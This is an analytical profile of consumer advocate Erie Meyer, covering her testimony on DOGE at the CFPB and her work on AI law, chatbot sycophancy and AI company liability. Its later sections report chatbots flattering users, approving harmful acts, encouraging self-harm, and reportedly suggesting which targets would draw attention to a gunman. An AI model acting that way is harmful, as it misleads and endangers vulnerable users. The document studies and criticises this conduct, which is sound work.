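Meyer testified that DOGE "broke the consumer complaint system". She said that at least 75 families facing imminent foreclosure were left in limbo, more than 16,000 complaints were stuck, and service members could no longer submit bank statements to show that a lender had overcharged them. She called DOGE's actions "a heist" rather than modernization, and accused it of demanding "God-tier access" to confidential investigation data while Musk was preparing a payment service at X, his social media company.

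Meyer gave no source for either number. Her written statement says 75, while the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform says "at least 75". Evidence in the lawsuit confirms the problem but not the count. Staff are supposed to review a complaint by hand when it includes an imminent foreclosure date, but the team that did this stopped work on February 10. On March 2, Matthew Pfaff, chief of staff of the complaint office, swore that there was "simply no one at the CFPB to help" people facing imminent foreclosure.

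Pfaff put the backlog at about 10,000 rather than 16,000, according to National Mortgage Professional's *'Five Men In A Room'*, though Meyer may have had a later count. The plaintiffs' law firm, Gupta Wessler (2025), had written that processing of "hundreds of thousands" of complaints had stopped. Pfaff's estimate deserves more weight because he helped run the office.

In 2024 the CFPB received about 8,700 complaints a day, so the backlog of 16,000 was less than two days' worth. If the whole system had stopped for three weeks, the backlog would have been more than ten times as large. Most complaints were probably still reaching companies automatically, while those that needed a person waited. "Broke" is therefore too broad, although the part that failed handled the most urgent cases. Meyer also did not tell the subcommittee that a month earlier a court had ordered the work to resume, or whether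 the families had since received help.

DOGE's access to data is better documented, since Jackson's timeline confirms that its staff got into every non-classified system. But Meyer offered no evidence that anyone had taken CFPB data for X, so "heist" was her judgment about motive. The conflict of interest was still serious, because the CFPB held confidential information about payment companies and Musk was about to compete with them.

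### The case for DOGE

The Republican majority began by noting that the federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, nearly 80 percent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. Nobody at the hearing disputed that this was a problem. Nancy Mace, who chaired the subcommittee, pointed to a system that processes about 20 million student aid applications a year. It is older than the Department of Education, which opened in 1980, and runs on COBOL, a language that few new programmers learn. John McGuire, another Republican, described how government staff process about 10,000 federal retirements a month by hand, using paper files that trucks deliver to a mine about 230 feet underground.

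All four witnesses agreed that replacing old systems would make government more efficient, and that the mine was not the best way to handle retirements. They also gave similar reasons for past failures. Graves named a lack of continuous support from senior leaders as the biggest barrier, and Kent and Meyer agreed.

That is also the best argument for DOGE. Reformers had complained for years that agency leaders lost interest in technology, and now a president had made it a priority on his first day and sent in people with the power to overrule managers. Coding tools had also improved. Kent said a housing department project to modernize 11 million lines of old code had taken several years and cost more than $5 million. She estimated that with newer tools the same work would take months and cost a tenth as much.

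The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2025) credited Trump, Musk and DOGE with "decisive action" on outdated systems. It named no system that DOGE had modernized, and its examples came mostly from Trump's first term. DOGE was three months old, so the lack of finished projects proves little. DOGE's dismissals are harder to reconcile with its stated purpose, because modern systems need skilled people to build and run them. Kent herself called for investment in federal employees' skills. The audit McGuire cited on slow retirement processing attributed the delays to insufficient staffing as well as paper.

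Mace asked each witness for the one thing the administration should do. Meyer said she would rehire 18F. She recalled a contractor who could not do basic technical work. The agency felt unable to drop the contractor because there was no time to find a replacement, but an agreement with 18F let her cancel the contract. Her dispute with DOGE was thus partly about who should cut waste, since she had cut some herself with help from 18F, which DOGE later closed.

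### Data access and savings

Whether DOGE's access was secure remains in dispute. A CFPB employee swore, under a pseudonym, that DOGE staff received full privileged access on February 7 without the required training or signed rules of use. Martinez had given a different account in another case. Meyer told Congress that although she had worked with every part of the CFPB as an executive, she could see only the data she needed, because an account with access to everything is an obvious target for attackers.

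The injunction did not settle whether the access was lawful, because the plaintiffs were challenging the closure of the agency. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally allows an agency's own staff to see personal records that they need for their work. The CFPB made the DOGE staff senior advisers and formally took on at least one of them, so the government can argue that they counted as agency staff. It is much harder to argue that they needed access to every system. Meyer was asked whether DOGE was complying with the act when it combined data from several agencies, and she said it was not.

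The evidence on savings is mostly a forecast. In its March 2026 staffing plan, the CFPB (2026) estimated that it would need $181.1 million from the Federal Reserve for the second half of the fiscal year, down from $268.6 million. The agency would save that $87.5 million only if it can carry out cuts that the appeals court has held up. The plan's supporters also have a good argument that the agency cannot keep all its staff on a much smaller budget, since Congress itself lowered the cap on its funding by about 46 percent in 2025.

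The estimate covers only the agency's own spending. Brian Shearer, then its head of policy planning, said in February 2025 that CFPB enforcement had returned more than $20 billion to consumers since its founding, on a yearly budget of just over $800 million. He was defending his own agency, and refunds from companies do not reduce government spending. Still, a fairly small drop in enforcement could cost the public more than $87.5 million. The first round of cuts also wasted money, because the CFPB paid employees to do nothing. The contracting officer warned that the government would pay once to end each contract and again to restart it.

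### Twice as many complaints

The complaint system survived and received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The CFPB blamed abuse by credit repair firms, which charge people to get damaging entries removed from their credit reports and can file complaints in bulk. Meyer replied that regulators who fail to act on complaints were at fault.

Both explanations are plausible. A firm that earns money by removing entries has a reason to dispute accurate ones repeatedly, which delays corrections for people with genuine errors. But if a credit reporting company ignores a valid complaint and no regulator intervenes, the customer has to complain again or pay someone else to do it. Inaction by the new leadership cannot be the whole explanation, because complaints had already roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024, when Chopra ran the CFPB and Meyer worked there. The total number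 of complaints doesn't show how much each cause contributed, so it would help to know how many complaints repeat the same text and how often companies correct something in response.

The March 2026 plan would cut the division that handles complaints and consumer education from 127 people to 90. This reduction is hard to justify on either account, because the agency needs staff both to identify abusive complaints and to act on genuine ones.

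### Organizing former technologists

After she resigned, Meyer helped organize former government technologists to defend the systems that hold Americans' data. She told the House subcommittee that federal employees were contacting her every day and urged its members to keep working with whistleblowers. Later in 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights nonprofit, gave her one of its annual awards for protecting Americans' data.

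## Work since 2025 and the argument that existing law covers AI

Meyer had new posts arranged within three months of resigning. The Benton Institute's *5 questions for Erie Meyer*, which summarizes her April 2025 interview with Politico, lists her as an incoming senior fellow at Georgetown University and at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. Georgetown Law announced on July 22 that she was joining its technology institute with Stephanie Nguyen, her former deputy at the FTC. The Knight Foundation funded both posts through a program for former federal officials. Meyer later became a senior fellow at Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, which Lina Khan directs with Lev Menand, a scholar of banking law. Columbia Law School lists her subjects as technology, surveillance and economic fairness.

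Her profiles differ on which of these posts she still holds. Columbia's profile lists all three as current, but Vanderbilt's lists her as a former fellow, and a profile at the Electronic Privacy Information Center puts both Vanderbilt and Georgetown in the past. Vanderbilt's page is likely the most reliable source on its own fellows, and Meyer signed a June 2026 op-ed with only the Columbia title. Columbia is therefore probably her only fellowship in late 2026, though the evidence that the Georgetown post has ended is weaker. She seems to have started at Columbia between November 2025, when she was using only the other two titles, and June 2026.

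### "Every law is an AI law"

Meyer told Politico in April 2025 that existing consumer protection law applied to AI. In June 2026 she told The Capitol Forum that "every law is an AI law," arguing that no existing law makes an exception for complex technology. The CFPB had applied the same reasoning to credit algorithms while she worked there.

The argument that existing laws apply to AI is hard to dispute, since fraud is illegal whether or not it involves software. But it leaves open whether an old law forbids what went wrong in a particular case. The duty to explain a credit refusal applies as easily when a computer model makes the decision as when a loan officer does, but no law from the 1970s covers how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager. A lawyer has to rely on a more general rule, such as the ban on deceptive business practices.

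Meyer looks mainly to the states for enforcement. Most states have their own version of the law the FTC enforces, and almost all state attorneys general are elected, so they have reason to care about voters' complaints. She recalled that even ten complaints on one topic were big news in the Ohio office. She also said that technologists who had left the CFPB, the FTC and the Justice Department were now working for states and cities.

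One of Meyer's own proposals goes beyond existing law. She compared a lawsuit to a fire truck and a bank examination to a smoke detector, and wanted government to have examination-style oversight of any technology that affects American life. State attorneys general and the FTC can demand records from a chatbot company, but they have no general power to send in examiners before anything has gone wrong. Congress or the states would almost certainly have to create that power.

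### The guide to chatbots for minors

The most practical version of her argument is a reference guide for enforcement officials, published on November 10, 2025. Meyer wrote it with Nguyen, the Washington privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), and Samuel Levine, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau. They summarized its message in EPIC's *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025) as "There is no AI exemption in the law."

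Suppose a company advertises a companion chatbot as safe emotional support for teenagers. Its own tests have shown that in long conversations the chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm. A 14-year-old confides in it, it encourages her, and she hurts herself. An attorney general could use several of the laws in the guide:

- **Deception.** The company told parents the product was safe when its tests suggested otherwise. The state has to show that the claim was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. It does not have to prove that the chatbot caused the girl's injury.
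- **Unfairness.** A practice can be illegal without any false claim if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Here the state does need evidence of harm.
- **Privacy.** If the company used her messages to target advertising, it may have broken a state privacy law. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before a company collects a young child's data, but it stops at age 13, so it would not cover her.

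The deception claim is the strongest, and it depends on what the company said about its product. It would be much harder to bring against a company that promised nothing. The privacy laws would punish misuse of the girl's data but not the advice that hurt her.

The guide also covers state laws written specifically for AI mental health tools and companion chatbots. California, for instance, now requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide, such as referring the user to a crisis line, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. EPIC is campaigning for a new model chatbot law, which suggests that even Meyer's co-authors do not think existing law is enough. Its position is consistent, because officials can use the laws they have while legislators fill the gaps.

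### Sycophancy

Much of Meyer's writing in this period is about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user instead of answering accurately or safely. Her main example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it was too flattering. By Meyer's account, ChatGPT had praised one user's plan to sell excrement on a stick. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

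With Nguyen and others, Meyer wrote a series of short papers on AI sycophancy, starting in July with Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025). The third, Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025), discussed remedies. According to Georgetown Law's *Reducing AI Sycophancy Risk* (2025), Meyer and her co-authors wanted companies to separate revenue decisions from safety oversight, judge employees partly on safety and allow independent audits. She also co-wrote a paper on Delta's use of AI to set air fares.

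For evidence of harm, Meyer relied on a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and counted how often they explicitly approved of what a user had done or planned to do:

| What the models received | Number | How often they approved |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48 percent more than people did |
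| Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51 percent |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as deception or self-harm | 6,560 | 47 percent |

The figure for general advice appears to be in percentage points, since the researchers measured it against a human rate of 39 percent. The figure for harmful acts excludes replies that took no clear side, and a typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. Roughly a tenth of all replies therefore expressed explicit approval, though some of the others may have implied it.

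The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger. People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

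This is strong evidence that a chatbot's attitude changes how people judge a quarrel, because the researchers assigned participants at random and the result held in all three experiments. It is weaker evidence about flattery alone. In the live chats, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Nobody talked to a neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) added a neutral chatbot for comparison and still found the effect described in its title. Other results are more mixed, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites research in which more agreement did not always bring more trust or better outcomes.

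### What the executives knew

*It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026), published by The Capitol Forum on June 13, 2026, opens with two shootings. A man who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had been exchanging messages with ChatGPT until minutes before. He asked how many deaths it would take to get national coverage, and ChatGPT suggested that an elementary school or a major college could attract attention regardless of the number. In the other case, OpenAI's systems had flagged the account of a person who allegedly later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Meyer wrote that staff had urged the company to intervene and that it "decided not to".

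Meyer gave a fuller description on The Capitol Forum's call five days later, saying that OpenAI had banned the person's account but that the person had managed to return. Her criticism, still a serious one, is that OpenAI did too little after its staff raised the alarm, not that it did nothing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized to the town.

She then argued that companies benefit when people debate whether AI is alive or has a right to free speech, because liability then seems to depend on understanding the technology. She proposed asking instead what the executives knew, and when, as the US government did in its case against the tobacco companies. The Justice Department argued that executives knew of the danger and hid it, so it did not need to show how a cigarette worked. Its complaint described a 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York where executives chose to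 answer the health evidence with a public relations campaign.

The comparison suggests what investigators should look for, but the op-ed cites no equivalent of the Plaza Hotel meeting. Meyer wrote that OpenAI knew about sycophancy before it released ChatGPT widely, and that nobody disputes this. As evidence, she cited a remark by Altman, quoted in the New Yorker, that a model which never said anything uncertain would lack "the magic that people like so much". Altman was talking about false statements, not flattery. OpenAI also announced the GPT-4o recall publicly, which makes it harder to argue that it concealed the problem afterward. It released the recalled update about a week after the Florida State shooting, so that update could not have contributed to the shooting.

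She also slightly overstated the sycophancy study. She named the Meta AI app among the chatbots tested, but the researchers tested Meta's underlying Llama models. She wrote that sycophantic chatbots had changed people's behavior, although the experiments measured what people said they intended to do. She quoted the preprint's claim that developers "lack incentives" to curb sycophancy. In the version published three months before her op-ed, the researchers wrote more cautiously that developers "may face little incentive".

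Meyer was also inconsistent about whether companies could make their chatbots less flattering without losing what people like about them. In the op-ed she asked whether executives knew that the valuable and dangerous properties were "inseparable". On the call she said it was a fallacy that chatbots have to fawn, since the researchers had built one that did not. The second view would help a plaintiff more, because product liability cases often depend on whether a safer design was practical. But the researchers' chatbot told users they were in the wrong, and people liked it less, so it does not show whether a balanced chatbot would sell.

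### The promise of computing power

Meyer's most specific accusation is that OpenAI made a "flat-out false" promise while it was raising money from investors. In 2023, the company promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date". Citing the New Yorker, Meyer wrote that the team got between one and two percent, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said the larger figure had "never been realistic". OpenAI has since dissolved the team.

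If the reported figures are right, OpenAI fell far short of its promise. The exact gap is uncertain because OpenAI promised twenty percent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, while the reported one to two percent is a share of its computing power generally. That total has grown enormously, so twenty percent of the earlier amount would be a much smaller share of it.

To prove that a broken promise was fraud, prosecutors would normally have to show that when OpenAI made the promise, it did not intend to keep it or knew that it could not. Murati's remark is relevant to that question, although it would be much stronger evidence if she had told her colleagues so in 2023. Even a successful fraud case would have little bearing on the shootings, since the team worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, not on how ChatGPT talks to troubled users.

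### Remedies and the attorneys general's letter

Most of the remedies Meyer proposed are old. She wanted product recalls, whistleblower protection, test results published before launch, named people responsible for each product, and executive pay tied to safety. Her simplest idea, and probably her best, is that a company withdrawing a model should tell everyone who used it and identify the messages the model wrote. The FTC required something similar of Flo, a period-tracking app that had shared users' health details with companies such as Facebook.

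A notice would cost companies little, since they usually keep chatbot conversations. It would also address a real problem, as *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens. It is unknown whether a notice would change anyone's mind. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken the reply's effect, but telling them later that it was unreliable might work better. Tying executives' pay to safety is harder, because a company would need a measure of safety that they could not easily game.

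Meyer added that 42 attorneys general had sent AI companies a specific list of changes in 2025 and that "it appears the companies have largely ignored it". Her claim could be true, but the op-ed does not establish it, because she did not compare the list with what each company had done. Companies may also have answered the attorneys general privately.

### The case against holding providers liable

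Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a good economic case against Meyer's approach in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. He argues that the law should put responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Someone who uses an AI model to trade shares knows what he is doing and can get legal advice, while the model's maker would have to guard against every possible misuse by millions of people. If makers could be held liable, plaintiffs would sue them because they have more money, and the person who broke the law would not have to pay. Solowey also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's view that full liability for everything AI produces would probably bankrupt the providers.

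Solowey was writing about financial crime, and his test leads to different results in other kinds of cases. A murderer is plainly more to blame than the chatbot he consulted, but he will not prevent the murder, and his victims cannot. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had seen the warning signs. A lonely 14-year-old is a poor judge of a chatbot's advice. Solowey's argument is much stronger when a user asked for ordinary information and gave no sign of what he intended. Meyer said she had heard the industry's answer that people could find the same material in a library. She replied that a reader can close a book, while a company may have designed its chatbot to encourage people and keep them coming back.

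*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, raises a different objection, that courts are the wrong place to write the rules. It accepts that negligence law has adapted to new technology many times. But that law requires "reasonable care", and nobody yet agrees on what this means for an AI developer. Judges without technical training would decide it one case at a time, and fifty states could reach different answers. Only large companies could afford the lawyers, so the commentary argues that Congress should set a national standard.

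This is a serious problem for general liability law, and Meyer's slogan does not resolve it. She told The Capitol Forum that the warning about innovation would be more persuasive if it did not come from the biggest firms, but the burden on small firms is a separate issue. State chatbot laws have so far diverged less than critics feared. ZwillGen, a technology law firm, found that 12 new ones share a basic structure and all regulate the company that offers the chatbot to the public.

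Congress could also weaken Meyer's strategy. Proposals to block state AI laws often spare "generally applicable" ones, which should protect the consumer laws she relies on, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* warns that it is often unclear which laws would qualify. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. In 2026 the House passed a children's online safety package, and legislators debated whether it should override state laws, according to Mondaq's *Protecting Kids from GenAI*.

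### What the lawsuits have to prove

Courts have begun to let such cases proceed. In 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after forming an intense bond with a chatbot. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. The ruling supports Meyer's argument because it meant that existing law could cover the facts Garcia alleged, but it did not decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

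Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and opened a criminal investigation. Meyer, who had no contact with him, was pleased that a Republican had acted. Eight more states sued on October 14. Their main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

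Causation will probably be hardest to prove where someone died. A product liability claim must connect the chatbot's design to the injury, and the Florida State gunman might well have attacked without the chatbot. The sycophancy study cannot establish that connection, because its live chats dealt with fairly minor personal conflicts. The states' claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety avoids much of this difficulty, since it concerns the company's own statements. For the same reason, it should be less vulnerable to the defense that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. Meyer dismissed the speech question as a distraction, but courts may still have to answer it.

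To show that OpenAI knowingly misled people, the states will need to learn what its tests found and who saw the results. Meyer said only officials with subpoena power could get those answers. The tobacco case depended on similar internal records, while Meyer had to rely on press reports for her op-ed.
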